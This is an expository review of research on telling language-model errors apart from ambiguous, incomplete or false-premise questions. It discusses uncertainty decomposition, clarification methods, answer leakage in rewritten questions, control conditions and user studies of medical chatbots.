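Suppose that the snake question has two equally likely readings, the 1967 film and the 2016 film. A model that always answers "Sterling Holloway" for 1967 and "Scarlett Johansson" for 2016 gives each name half of the time overall. With base-2 logarithms, which measure entropy in bits, the total is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

Once the question specifies the film, the answers no longer vary, so the whole bit comes from the question.

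Now suppose the model picks one of the same two names at random, with equal probability, whichever film the question specifies. Each name again makes up half of the answers, so the total uncertainty is still one bit. But specifying the film doesn't reduce it, so the whole bit comes from the model. Someone who saw only the pooled answers couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Most real cases would be mixtures, like the third row here:

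| Answers for the 1967 film | Answers for the 2016 film | Total | Question's part | Model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway 100% | Johansson 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Holloway 90%, Elba 10% | Johansson 90%, Elba 10% | 1.37 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.47 bits |

The calculation measures how much the answers disagree, not whether they are right. If a model always answers "Idris Elba" for 1967 and "Scarlett Johansson" for 2016, the result is the same as in the first row, with one bit from the question and none from the model, even though half of the model's answers are false on every reading. A model that answers "Johansson" for both films scores zero on both parts, although the question is ambiguous and the model is wrong about 1967. The tester still has to check the answer to each reading against a source.

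Hou and colleagues tested whether the question's part of the uncertainty is larger for ambiguous questions. They used GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA and had GPT-4 write the clarifications. The question's part distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how confident it was that the question was ambiguous. The AUROC was 0.813 on a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, which they generated with ChatGPT.

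The question's part should be zero for a clear question, but on AmbigQA it averaged 0.28 for clear questions, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones, so a small positive value is only weak evidence that a question has a second reading.

### Is the remaining variation the model's fault?

Some clear questions have several right answers, such as one that asks for either side in the English Civil War. A model that names each side half of the time is never wrong, but Hou and colleagues' method would attribute one bit of uncertainty to the model. They acknowledge that this attribution assumes ambiguity is the only source of variation a better model couldn't remove, and that it departs from the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty.

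Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, build on this objection. They show that even a model with perfect knowledge can have variation left after clarification, and they divide the total into three parts:

- **Specification:** the variation that would go away if the user's meaning were clear.
- **Residual:** the variation that remains within a single model's answers after clarification.
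- **Epistemic:** the disagreement between different models, or different versions of one model.

The question "Who voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 film of The Jungle Book?" is clear. If one model always answers "Holloway" and another always answers "Johansson", testing either one alone would give a total uncertainty of zero, because its answers never vary. Testing them together gives one bit, all of it from disagreement between the models. Hou and colleagues' equation is the special case with a single model, so it has no term for this disagreement. Adding models exposes some errors that a model makes consistently, but not those that all the models share.

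Vashurin and colleagues tested how well each part detects ambiguity on 1,971 AmbigQA questions. The specification part had an AUROC of 0.60–0.67 across their three setups, while the total had only 0.52–0.53, little better than guessing. The residual part was also close to guessing at detecting ambiguity, but it was the best of the three at predicting wrong answers to questions of a familiar kind. These results support separating the parts, although an AUROC of 0.67 is too low to settle whether any single question is ambiguous.

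Other researchers use similar names for different quantities. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides the variation in answers into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in choosing words. It measures input ambiguity by collecting one answer to each of several paraphrases of the question. This is essentially the rewording test without repeated runs, so a clear question can score high because the model is sensitive to wording or because its answers vary by chance.

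### The result depends on the list of readings

When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with ones written by AmbigQA's annotators, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898. With clarifications from a smaller model trained for the task, it was 0.671. Because the equation was the same each time, much of the method's accuracy depends on who writes the clarifications.

A list of a question's possible readings can leave one out. For example, a list of the two Disney films omits the 1989 Japanese series. The variation due to that reading is then not measured, and "Terrence Scammell", an answer based on the series, looks like something the model made up.

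*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a clarification can also fail to settle the question. For example, "Who voiced the snake in Disney's The Jungle Book?" still fits both films. If the model sometimes answers Holloway and sometimes Johansson, the calculation attributes that variation to the model, although the poor clarification caused it.

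Finally, the list can give readings the wrong weight. Suppose the model answers correctly for each film, but nine of the ten clarifications concern the 2016 film. The question's part then drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, although neither the question nor the model has changed.

A more basic objection, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, is that a model has to interpret a question before it can rephrase it, so its rephrasings may all reflect the one reading it chose. Comparing the answers to those rephrasings would then miss the ambiguity. They instead change the wording by fixed rules that don't require understanding the question, such as replacing "Who" with "Which person", swapping a word for a synonym or adding "Hey so" at the start. They pool the answers to the original question and its variants, and take disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity.

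The objection applies more to paraphrasing than to a method that explicitly asks for different readings, whose main risk is leaving some out. The rules also brought only a modest improvement. Averaged over two sets of text questions and two sets of image questions, their AUROC was 0.62–0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.53–0.58 for semantic entropy. On the AmbigQA questions, the rules' AUROC was 0.50–0.63. Chen and colleagues had attached a Wikipedia passage to each of these questions, which may have favoured one reading.

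### CLUES: separate scores for ambiguity and instability

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) presents CLUES, a method for questions about medical records. In its application, a language model translates a question into a database query, runs it and reports the result. Users may not notice that their question is ambiguous. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" may refer to patients' age now or at diagnosis, and the two counts can differ.

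CLUES starts with a list of interpretations and has the model produce several answers for each, usually three. Another language model then rates how similar the interpretations are to each other and how similar the answers are. From these ratings CLUES computes two scores:

- The **ambiguity score** is an entropy that measures how much the interpretations differ in meaning.
- The **instability score** measures how much the answers still differ after the differences between interpretations have been taken into account.

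Hou and colleagues can find the question's part by subtraction, but this fails here because CLUES uses graded similarities and a different kind of entropy. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tried subtraction, 37–60% of the instability scores came out negative, depending on the dataset. They instead adjust the table of similarities before computing the entropy:

S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + εI)⁻¹ W_IR

W_RR holds the similarities between answers, and W_II holds those between interpretations. W_RI and W_IR record which interpretation each answer came from, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number (0.001) that keeps the calculation stable. The subtracted term is the part of the similarity between answers that the interpretations explain. S is what remains, and its entropy is the instability score.

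The first test of CLUES used known interpretations and covered 109 clinical questions, five models and four temperature settings. A case counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its answers were right, with each answer judged against the interpretation that produced it.

The instability score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.600 for a similar entropy computed from the answers alone. The gains were smaller on general questions. On 300 questions from AmbigQA, the AUROC was 0.627 compared with 0.550, and on 300 questions whose answers depend on time or place, it was 0.641 against 0.567.

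In the clinical test, the instability score did better in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and temperature. All three exceptions involved Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the five models. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi suggest that its errors were mostly consistent wrong answers, which an instability score can't detect.

### CLUES without known interpretations

Real users don't supply a list of interpretations, so Ziletti and D'Ambrosi ran a second clinical test in which a model generated the list. They graded only the final answer to each question. The instability score no longer had an advantage. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.687 for the simpler entropy, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The models were right 95.6% of the time, which left only 95 errors to predict.

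The researchers then used the two scores together. They divided the cases at the median of each score, which produced four groups of similar size:

| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested response | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Give the answer | 8 of 542 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask for clarification | 18 of 548 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review it | 21 of 550 | 3.8% |
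| High | High | Do both | 48 of 540 | 8.9% |

The last group contains a quarter of the cases but 51% of the errors. Reviewing it would catch about twice as many errors as reviewing a random quarter, but 91% of its answers are right. The 95 errors also come from repeatedly asking the same 109 questions under different conditions, so a few difficult questions may account for many of them.

The table shows where errors are common, but not what caused them. Before attributing the second group's 18 errors to the questions, we would need to know whether clarifying the questions would remove those errors, and Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did not test this.

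Instability scores were harder to interpret when the system could retrieve relevant material, because right and wrong answers both became more stable. For GPT-OSS, a model with openly available weights, the median instability score fell from 0.113 to 0.030 for right answers and from 0.296 to 0.025 for wrong ones, so wrong answers no longer stood out as less stable. A tester who wants to use instability as a warning sign should therefore also run the question without retrieval.

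### CircleClar: the readings that a model knows

Even a complete list of readings can be the wrong one for judging a particular model. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a given model can produce. The snake question has the same world ambiguity for every model, but its model ambiguity is one for a model that has information only about the 2016 film.

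Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model has available by going from an answer to a clarification and back:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the original question, and combine the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question to which that would be the only correct answer, without naming it.
3. Ask the model each clarified question ten times.
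4. Keep an answer if it is the most common reply to its own clarified question and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

Suppose the model lists Holloway, Johansson and Elba. For Holloway, it writes "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" and answers "Holloway" nine times out of ten, so Holloway stays on the list. For Elba, it can only write something like "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?", and it answers "Johansson", so Elba comes off the list. The number of answers left suggests whether the model should decline (none), answer (one) or ask for clarification (more than one).

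The model could also complete the cycle with the clarification "Who voiced the tiger?", because the answer is Elba. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a clarification whose meaning is unrelated to the original question, but consider it unlikely in practice because the model writes each clarification from that question.

They scored the lists of answers with F1. CircleClar had the best average F1 in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It helped small models most. These are the scores out of 100 for two OpenAI models on 100 carefully checked questions:

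| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 50 times for one answer | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Ask once for all plausible answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Hou and colleagues' clarifications | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |

With GPT-5.5, the whole cycle was hardly better than asking once for all plausible answers. Hou and colleagues' approach did best, although Tang and colleagues had chosen its cut-off for each model and dataset to maximise its F1. CircleClar also had an advantage, because the reference list for each model contained the correct answers that model reliably gave to the dataset's clarified questions, a test much like the last two steps of CircleClar.

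Tang and colleagues also compared CircleClar with four other ambiguity detectors, including Hou and colleagues' method. They counted a question as ambiguous only if the model had at least two correct answers available. CircleClar did best overall, while most of the others were close to guessing. Earlier studies reported better results, but this isn't a contradiction, because they tested whether the question itself was ambiguous. A detector can do that well and still be poor at telling whether a particular model should have noticed the ambiguity.

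### Errors in the lists that people write

AmbigQA is the main benchmark for nearly all these methods, so faults in its lists affect most of the figures above. Tang and colleagues checked the dataset by hand and found questions whose supposed readings were really different questions. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" has one answer, but the annotators added a second by restricting the question to women. They also treated "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous because it has two parts.

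Other questions were ambiguous, but their lists left out some readings, included several clarifications that led to the same answer, or gave a false answer. For example, the dataset put the filming of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* in 1974 instead of 1973. Tang and colleagues corrected such problems to make the set of 100 questions in the table, 96 of which come from AmbigQA.

A good check on a proposed reading is whether a user could have meant it by the original words. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" passes this check. "Who voiced the snake in the first film to use computer animation?" fails, even though it may have a definite answer, because nothing in the original question suggests the condition about computer animation.

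### Two kinds of error that CircleClar misses

CircleClar can keep only answers that the model lists in the first step. Tang and colleagues note that a model may answer correctly when the question specifies a reading but never produce that reading unprompted. If a model doesn't list Holloway but answers "Holloway" whenever the year is in the question, CircleClar underestimates the model's knowledge. The tester can catch this by adding readings from a source such as a catalogue of film adaptations.

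The second kind is a falsehood that the model repeats. If it consistently names Elba as the voice of the snake in the 1967 film, it will list him as an answer, write a question about that film and answer "Elba" ten times. Because those answers match the one it listed, CircleClar counts the falsehood as a valid answer. Tang and colleagues write that such errors are generally hard to tell from knowledge without access to a model's internal workings, but the film's cast list would reveal this one.

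### Why a single uncertainty score fails under ambiguity

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why scores such as semantic entropy work on clear questions and fail on ambiguous ones. If a question has one correct answer and a model divides its replies evenly between two, it can be right at most half the time. High entropy on such a question therefore guarantees a high risk of error. A model can also be confidently wrong when entropy is low, but a model with good average accuracy and confidence can't make such errors often.

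If both answers are correct, the model may be right to divide its probability evenly between them. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on a model's answer probabilities can distinguish this case from one where only one answer is correct, because the probabilities are identical in both. The listing methods add information by asking clarified questions, but they still don't show which answers are correct.

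The researchers tested this with six models. They scored how well semantic entropy ranked cases by how far the model was from the truth, using a measure that works like AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA, where questions were assumed to have one answer, but 0.52–0.59 and 0.57–0.67 on two sets of questions with several answers. The score for disagreement between three different models fell from 0.85–0.87 on TriviaQA to about 0.51 on the first of these sets and about 0.59 on the second.

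Part of this drop comes from an unusual definition of error. For a question with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how often a model should give each one. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", their estimate was 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is far from these proportions, so it counts as badly wrong even though its answer is always correct. Their results are a good reason not to rely on a single score. But they studied only questions that still have several right answers when worded precisely, so they did not test methods that clarify the question first.

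*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* uses an ordinary definition of error and also finds that uncertainty scores predict errors better on clear questions. The researchers trained a program to estimate how ambiguous a question is, and used the estimate to adjust the uncertainty scores. To test the scores, they withheld the answers rated least reliable and measured how well this removed errors, on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the adjustment improved the result for semantic entropy, one of the six scores they tested, from 0.421 to 0.513. The result for all six scores combined improved much less, from 0.555 to 0.571.

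The program's estimates helped semantic entropy more than the annotators' own labels, which raised its score only to 0.471. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also reflect how difficult a question is, and some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong. So the improvement doesn't show that the program correctly identified which questions were ambiguous.

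It identified them only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69–0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.61–0.65 on two other datasets. One of its successes was "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which can mean all 256 levels or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Semantic entropy alone implied a 73.8% chance of error. The adjustment brought the estimate close to zero, and the model's answer was acceptable. But the program had given this question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has only one answer.

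## How many errors disappear when missing details are supplied?

Listing a question's possible readings shows only that it could be unclear. To test whether this caused the error, a tester supplies the missing detail and checks whether the error goes away. In the experiments that have done this, completing the question usually removed between a fifth and a half of the errors. Some of these figures are probably too high, because rewritten questions can also give away part of the answer.

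### Removing a detail from a clear question

The cleanest method is to remove a detail from a complete question, because the tester then knows exactly what is missing. Sadi and colleagues removed the main person or thing from 142 questions and asked five models both versions of each question once, at temperature zero.

The models answered 471 of the 710 incomplete prompts and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. On the other 33.7% of the incomplete prompts, they asked for the missing detail or declined to answer.

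In 469 cases, a model answered both the incomplete and the complete version of a question. About 244 of the answers to the incomplete version were wrong, and in 97 of those cases (about 40%) the model answered the complete version correctly. In 20 other cases, the model was right on the incomplete version and wrong on the complete one, which a missing detail can't explain. If chance or wording also accounts for about 20 of the 97 improvements, the missing detail explains 77 errors, or 32% of the 244.

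Excluding the 14 questions that referred to unseen answer options, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the detail was missing, a slightly larger increase than with those questions included.

For its main hypothesis, the study instead compared complete general-knowledge questions (28.9% wrong) with incomplete specialist questions (67.2% wrong). That 38-point gap does not isolate the effect of missing details, because the subject changes along with the wording. Across both versions, the models got 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones wrong, a gap of 23 points. The gap between incomplete and complete questions was only 13 points. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, so they would be hard even when clearly written.

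The results also depend heavily on how clarification requests are graded. Two of the researchers graded the answers and agreed closely, but both had marked most clarification requests as wrong. After a later check, the team reclassified 247 replies, 238 of which were to incomplete questions. Counting all 238 as errors would have raised the error rate on incomplete questions to 68% and more than doubled the apparent harm from the missing detail.

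### Completing questions that were already unclear

A real user's question has no complete version to compare it with, so someone has to write one. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, did this for four benchmarks. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require several steps. The experiment had four stages:

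1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, labelled each question as fully specified or underspecified and explained why.
2. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all the questions without any documents.
3. The same two models rewrote the underspecified questions. They saw the accepted answer and Qwen's explanation.
4. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten.

Qwen labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified. These shares are rough, because it classified only 71% of the questions correctly in one test set and 77% in another. It also flagged some questions that are difficult but clear, such as one about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. Qwen identified the composer as Franz Liszt and the disease as typhoid, but called the question underspecified because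 the father's cause of death is contested. FRAMES contains many questions of this type, so its 53.4% may partly reflect difficulty.

A judge model scored how well each answer to the underspecified questions matched the accepted one, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, before and after | Shortfall removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
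| Natural Questions | 58.0 → 73.4 | 37% | 54.9 → 68.1 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2 → 61.3 | 33% | 45.3 → 60.5 | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3 → 92.8 | 54% | 84.3 → 87.6 | 21% |
| FRAMES | 27.2 → 51.5 | 33% | 42.0 → 54.6 | 22% |

The researchers conclude that many apparent failures come from the question rather than the model, but in seven of the eight comparisons, most of the shortfall from 100 remained after the rewrite.

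They call the improvement an upper bound because the rewriter saw the accepted answer and so knew which reading to choose. A rewriter with only the original question would sometimes choose the wrong one. The bound isn't strict, because Qwen still classified at least about 14% of each set of rewrites as underspecified, and better rewriting might have raised the scores further.

### Does the rewrite clarify the question or solve it?

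A rewriter that has seen the answer can do more than clarify the question. Huang and colleagues list eight rewrites that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and some are fair clarifications. For example, one rewrite changed "Which month of the year came second in the Roman calendar?" to ask about the early calendar, in which March came first.

Other rewrites supplied part of the answer or a step needed to reach it. One question asked who was king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. The rewrite named the attack, the Bath School bombing of 18 May 1927, so the model no longer had to identify it. Another question asked for the umbrella term for Rutgers and many Ivy League universities. The accepted answer is "colonial colleges", and the rewrite asked for a category based on their founding in the colonial period.

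Some rewrites changed the question to fit the accepted answer. For "Who is the richest club in the championship?", the accepted answer was Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer of Leicester City was marked wrong. But the Championship is the second tier of English football, and Manchester City plays in the top tier, the Premier League. The rewrite asked about the Premier League instead. The fault may well have been in the answer key, so the improved score is weak evidence about either the wording or the model.

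Huang and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring how many words the rewrites shared with the accepted answers. The average scores were about 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which they took as evidence that leaks were marginal. But even obvious leaks score low on these measures. One of them divides the shared words by the number of distinct words in the question and answer together. The rewrite about colonial colleges shares one word out of 22, for a score of 0.05. If it had contained the whole answer, it would still have scored 2/22, or 0.09.

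Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, tried harder to prevent leaks. They had a model remove the answer from a background passage about each question, and a rewriter then used the passage to clarify the question. Across 15 datasets, 19 models shown only the rewritten questions scored an average of 13.0 percentage points higher than with the original questions. On a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

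The rewriter's instructions included the answer, which the passage did not contain, and told the rewriter not to reveal it. A judge model rated how much each question revealed about the answer, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that revealed more than the original. This should catch obvious leaks but may miss subtler ones, especially as the judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the three rewriters.

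One of their examples shows how hard it is to clarify a question without hinting at the answer. The original question asks what kind of lasers use crystals of zinc sulfide, and the rewrite asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The passage mentions the lasers but not the spectrum, so the rewriter probably learned from the answer that the question was about wavelength. The rewrite is a reasonable way to clarify a vague question, but it also leaves only a few possible answers, such as infrared and ultraviolet, which makes guessing much easier.

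Two other results suggest that the rewriter's access to the answer mattered. Putting the passage before the original question didn't help on average, though it should have if the models had failed for lack of background. The rewrites beat that combination by 13.5 points, slightly more than they beat the original question alone.

The improvement also disappeared when the answering model had to rewrite the question itself, using the same passage, before answering. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that rewriting and answering compete for the model's attention. A simpler explanation is that the separate rewriter had the correct answer in its prompt, while the answering model almost certainly did not. Testing a separate rewriter without the answer would have shown which explanation is right, but the study didn't include that test.

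On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the rewritten questions had no consistent advantage over the original questions preceded by the passage, so added background could explain much of GPT-5-mini's large improvement. Even a passage that doesn't contain the answer may include steps that lead to it.

### A control with the same length and no new detail

A completed question is also longer than the original and worded differently, and either change could affect the answer. To separate these effects, a tester needs a third version that is as long as the completed one but adds nothing relevant. Here is the earlier invented example with such a version added:

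| Version | Question | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book? | 60% |
| Padded | Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, a famous story? | 55% |
| Completed | Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, released in 1967? | 8% |

The padding accounts for 5 of the 52 points, so the year accounts for the other 47. The padding has to be true of every version of the story, or it would rule out some readings. None of the experiments above included such a control. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, the control would replace "Geronimo" with a phrase of similar length that doesn't identify anyone.

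Lengthening a prompt may barely affect average accuracy but still change many individual answers. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) compares prompts that contain an instruction once with prompts that contain it twice. Accuracy was 60.21% in both conditions, but the number of right answers differed in 341 of the 2,100 combinations of model and question. Of these, 170 had more right answers with two copies and 171 had more with one. The padded version is therefore most useful when the tester wants to explain a single error.

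A control can also make results worse. In one test in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), correct results fell from 68 out of 69 to 59 when researchers paraphrased a model's earlier reasoning, keeping its length within 10% of the original. If padding similarly makes a question harder, comparing the completed version only with the padded one would exaggerate the effect of supplying the missing detail. The tester should compare the original, padded and completed versions.

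Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, used a similar control to look for leaks in a different setting, where one model rewrites retrieved documents before another model answers from them. They looked at 477 HotpotQA questions for which the rewritten text contained the accepted answer. Scores are F1 for the words shared with that answer:

| Text given to the answering model | Score |
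|---|---|
| Original documents | 23.9 |
| Rewritten text | 54.4 |
| Rewritten text with the answer masked | 20.0 |
| Rewritten text with an equal number of other words masked | 50.6 |

Across 12 such experiments, masking the answer lowered scores by 28–64 points more than masking other words. The rewriting may still have been useful, because a good summary of the documents should contain the answer. Masking the answer would be a stronger test of a rewritten question, which shouldn't contain it. The tester could also mask each added detail in turn to see which one the improvement depends on. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, searching for the exact answer misses hints that are worded differently, so it would not flag the question about the electromagnetic spectrum.

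The best person to complete a question is someone who knows what the user meant but not what the answer is, because preventing the answer from leaking into the question is safer than searching for leaks afterwards.

### How often do models ask for the missing detail?

The user usually knows the missing detail, so a model can often get it by asking. The 33.7% in Sadi and colleagues' study is high compared with other results. Zhang and colleagues made 250 real queries vaguer in two ways, first by obscuring the user's goal and then by also removing details. These are the shares of queries on which three commercial models asked a question:

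| Model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Part of the difference is probably that some missing details are easier to notice than others. "Of which tribe was this chief?" obviously refers to someone the user hasn't named, while a model can write a plausible reply to "Help me work on this article" without the missing details. Sadi and colleagues also counted refusals along with questions.

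When models didn't ask for the missing details, they rarely told the user that they were guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers to Sadi and colleagues' incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A confident tone is also not evidence that a question was complete. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% of the time when it was complete, and the difference was not statistically significant.

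Su and Cardie found that adding Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. A passage can supply a fact the model lacks, but it doesn't show what the user meant, such as which film they had in mind. Models also asked for clarification even less often when they were given the passages.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether asking questions improves the final reply. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the details of the user's full request, not on whether its facts were right. Instructing Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions raised its score on the vaguest queries from 0.38 to 0.50. On complete queries, the score barely changed (0.58 to 0.59), so most of the improvement on vague queries probably came from the details the model obtained. The instruction closed about 60% of the gap between vague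 and complete queries, even though the model still asked in fewer than half of the vague cases.

Training the model to ask good questions raised the score on the vaguest queries further, to 0.67. But it also raised the score on complete queries from 0.58 to 0.74, although the trained model seldom asked questions about them. Roughly half of the total improvement on vague queries may therefore come from something other than recovering missing details.

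### When people describe the problem themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let ordinary people decide which details to leave out, whereas researchers or programs decided in the experiments so far. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

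When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than participants without an assigned chatbot, and they named relevant conditions less often.

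It would be wrong to attribute this whole drop to missing details. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see how often each model had named a relevant condition:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate at which the models named a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the problem. Missing details can explain at most those 26 points. At least 34 more points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of which were correct, and participants were poor at picking out the correct ones.

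Even the 26 points partly reflect differences in what was asked, as well as missing details. The models given the full scenario were also asked directly to name all relevant conditions, while some participants asked narrower questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

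The transcripts also contain errors that the models made with the information they had. In two conversations, the model's first reply was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant supplied more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

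The data are from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, so tests of newer models that use simulated users may overstate how well real people would do. Zhang and colleagues' figures also come from a simulated user.

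## Who is at fault when the question contains a false assumption or pushes for an answer?

A question can contain every detail a model needs, have only one reasonable reading and still lead to a wrong answer. This happens when the user includes a falsehood or presses for one, which can take three forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| False premise | How did Scarlett Johansson prepare to voice the snake in Disney's 1967 film of The Jungle Book? |
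| Hint at the expected answer | Who voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 film of The Jungle Book? I think it was Scarlett Johansson. |
| Pressure after a correct reply | The model answers "Sterling Holloway", and the user replies that this is wrong. |

Johansson was born in 1984, so any direct answer to the first question is false, and the model has to reject the premise to be right. When the question contains a hint, the model can still name Holloway. When the user pressures the model, it has already named Holloway, so it probably isn't missing the fact.

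### Asking the question both ways

To find out whether misleading wording caused an error, a tester asks a neutral version of the question first and then the misleading one. The two versions need separate conversations, because the model's answer to the neutral version would help it detect the falsehood in the misleading one.

In the earlier invented example, the model correctly answered "Holloway" in 92 of 100 runs when the question specified the 1967 film. Suppose the tester then asks 100 times how Johansson prepared for that film, which she wasn't in. The model corrects the mistake in 55 replies and describes her preparation in the other 45. The error rate has risen from 8% to 45%, so the false premise accounts for 37 percentage points. The 92 correct answers also suggest that the model could have rejected the premise, because it usually had the fact it needed. If it had failed the neutral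 question too, it might have lacked that fact.

A third version with a true premise is a useful control. A model that rejects every premise would do well on false ones, but it would also reject the true premise when asked how Holloway prepared for the role. If the fact is a number, the tester can write the false version by halving or doubling it.

*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a question with a false premise. The question states that Ortegal, a district in north-west Spain, has three municipalities, including Cerdido, and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four: Cerdido, Ortigueira, Cariño and Mañón. GPT-4o accepted the premise and named Mañón and Val de San Vicente. When the prompt also told it to check the question for mistakes, GPT-4o corrected the number and listed all four.

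The false premise explains why GPT-4o named only two municipalities. It doesn't explain why the model named Val de San Vicente, which isn't in Ortegal, because Mañón and Cariño would have fitted the premise just as well. So the first error came from the question and the second from the model.

### How often do models correct a false premise?

Zeng and colleagues wrote 14,696 faulty prompts and tested 13 models on a tenth of them, mixed with an equal number of sound questions. The models' average F1 score was 47.0 out of 100 for noticing a fault and 22.6 for correcting it. Claude 3.5 did best, with 64.0 and 30.2.

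These scores are a poor measure of how models handle false premises. Only about a fifth of the prompts contained a factual error, while about half had language mistakes or missing details. Ignoring a misspelling and answering the question is usually the right response, but here it counted as a failure. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

In studies of particular kinds of falsehood, models have accepted anywhere from none to nearly all of the falsehoods. The open models in Dasu and colleagues' study nearly always accepted requests that named a fictional JavaScript package. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths it tested, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. The replies to the believer, the kind of user who most needed a correction, were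 more complex and harder to read.

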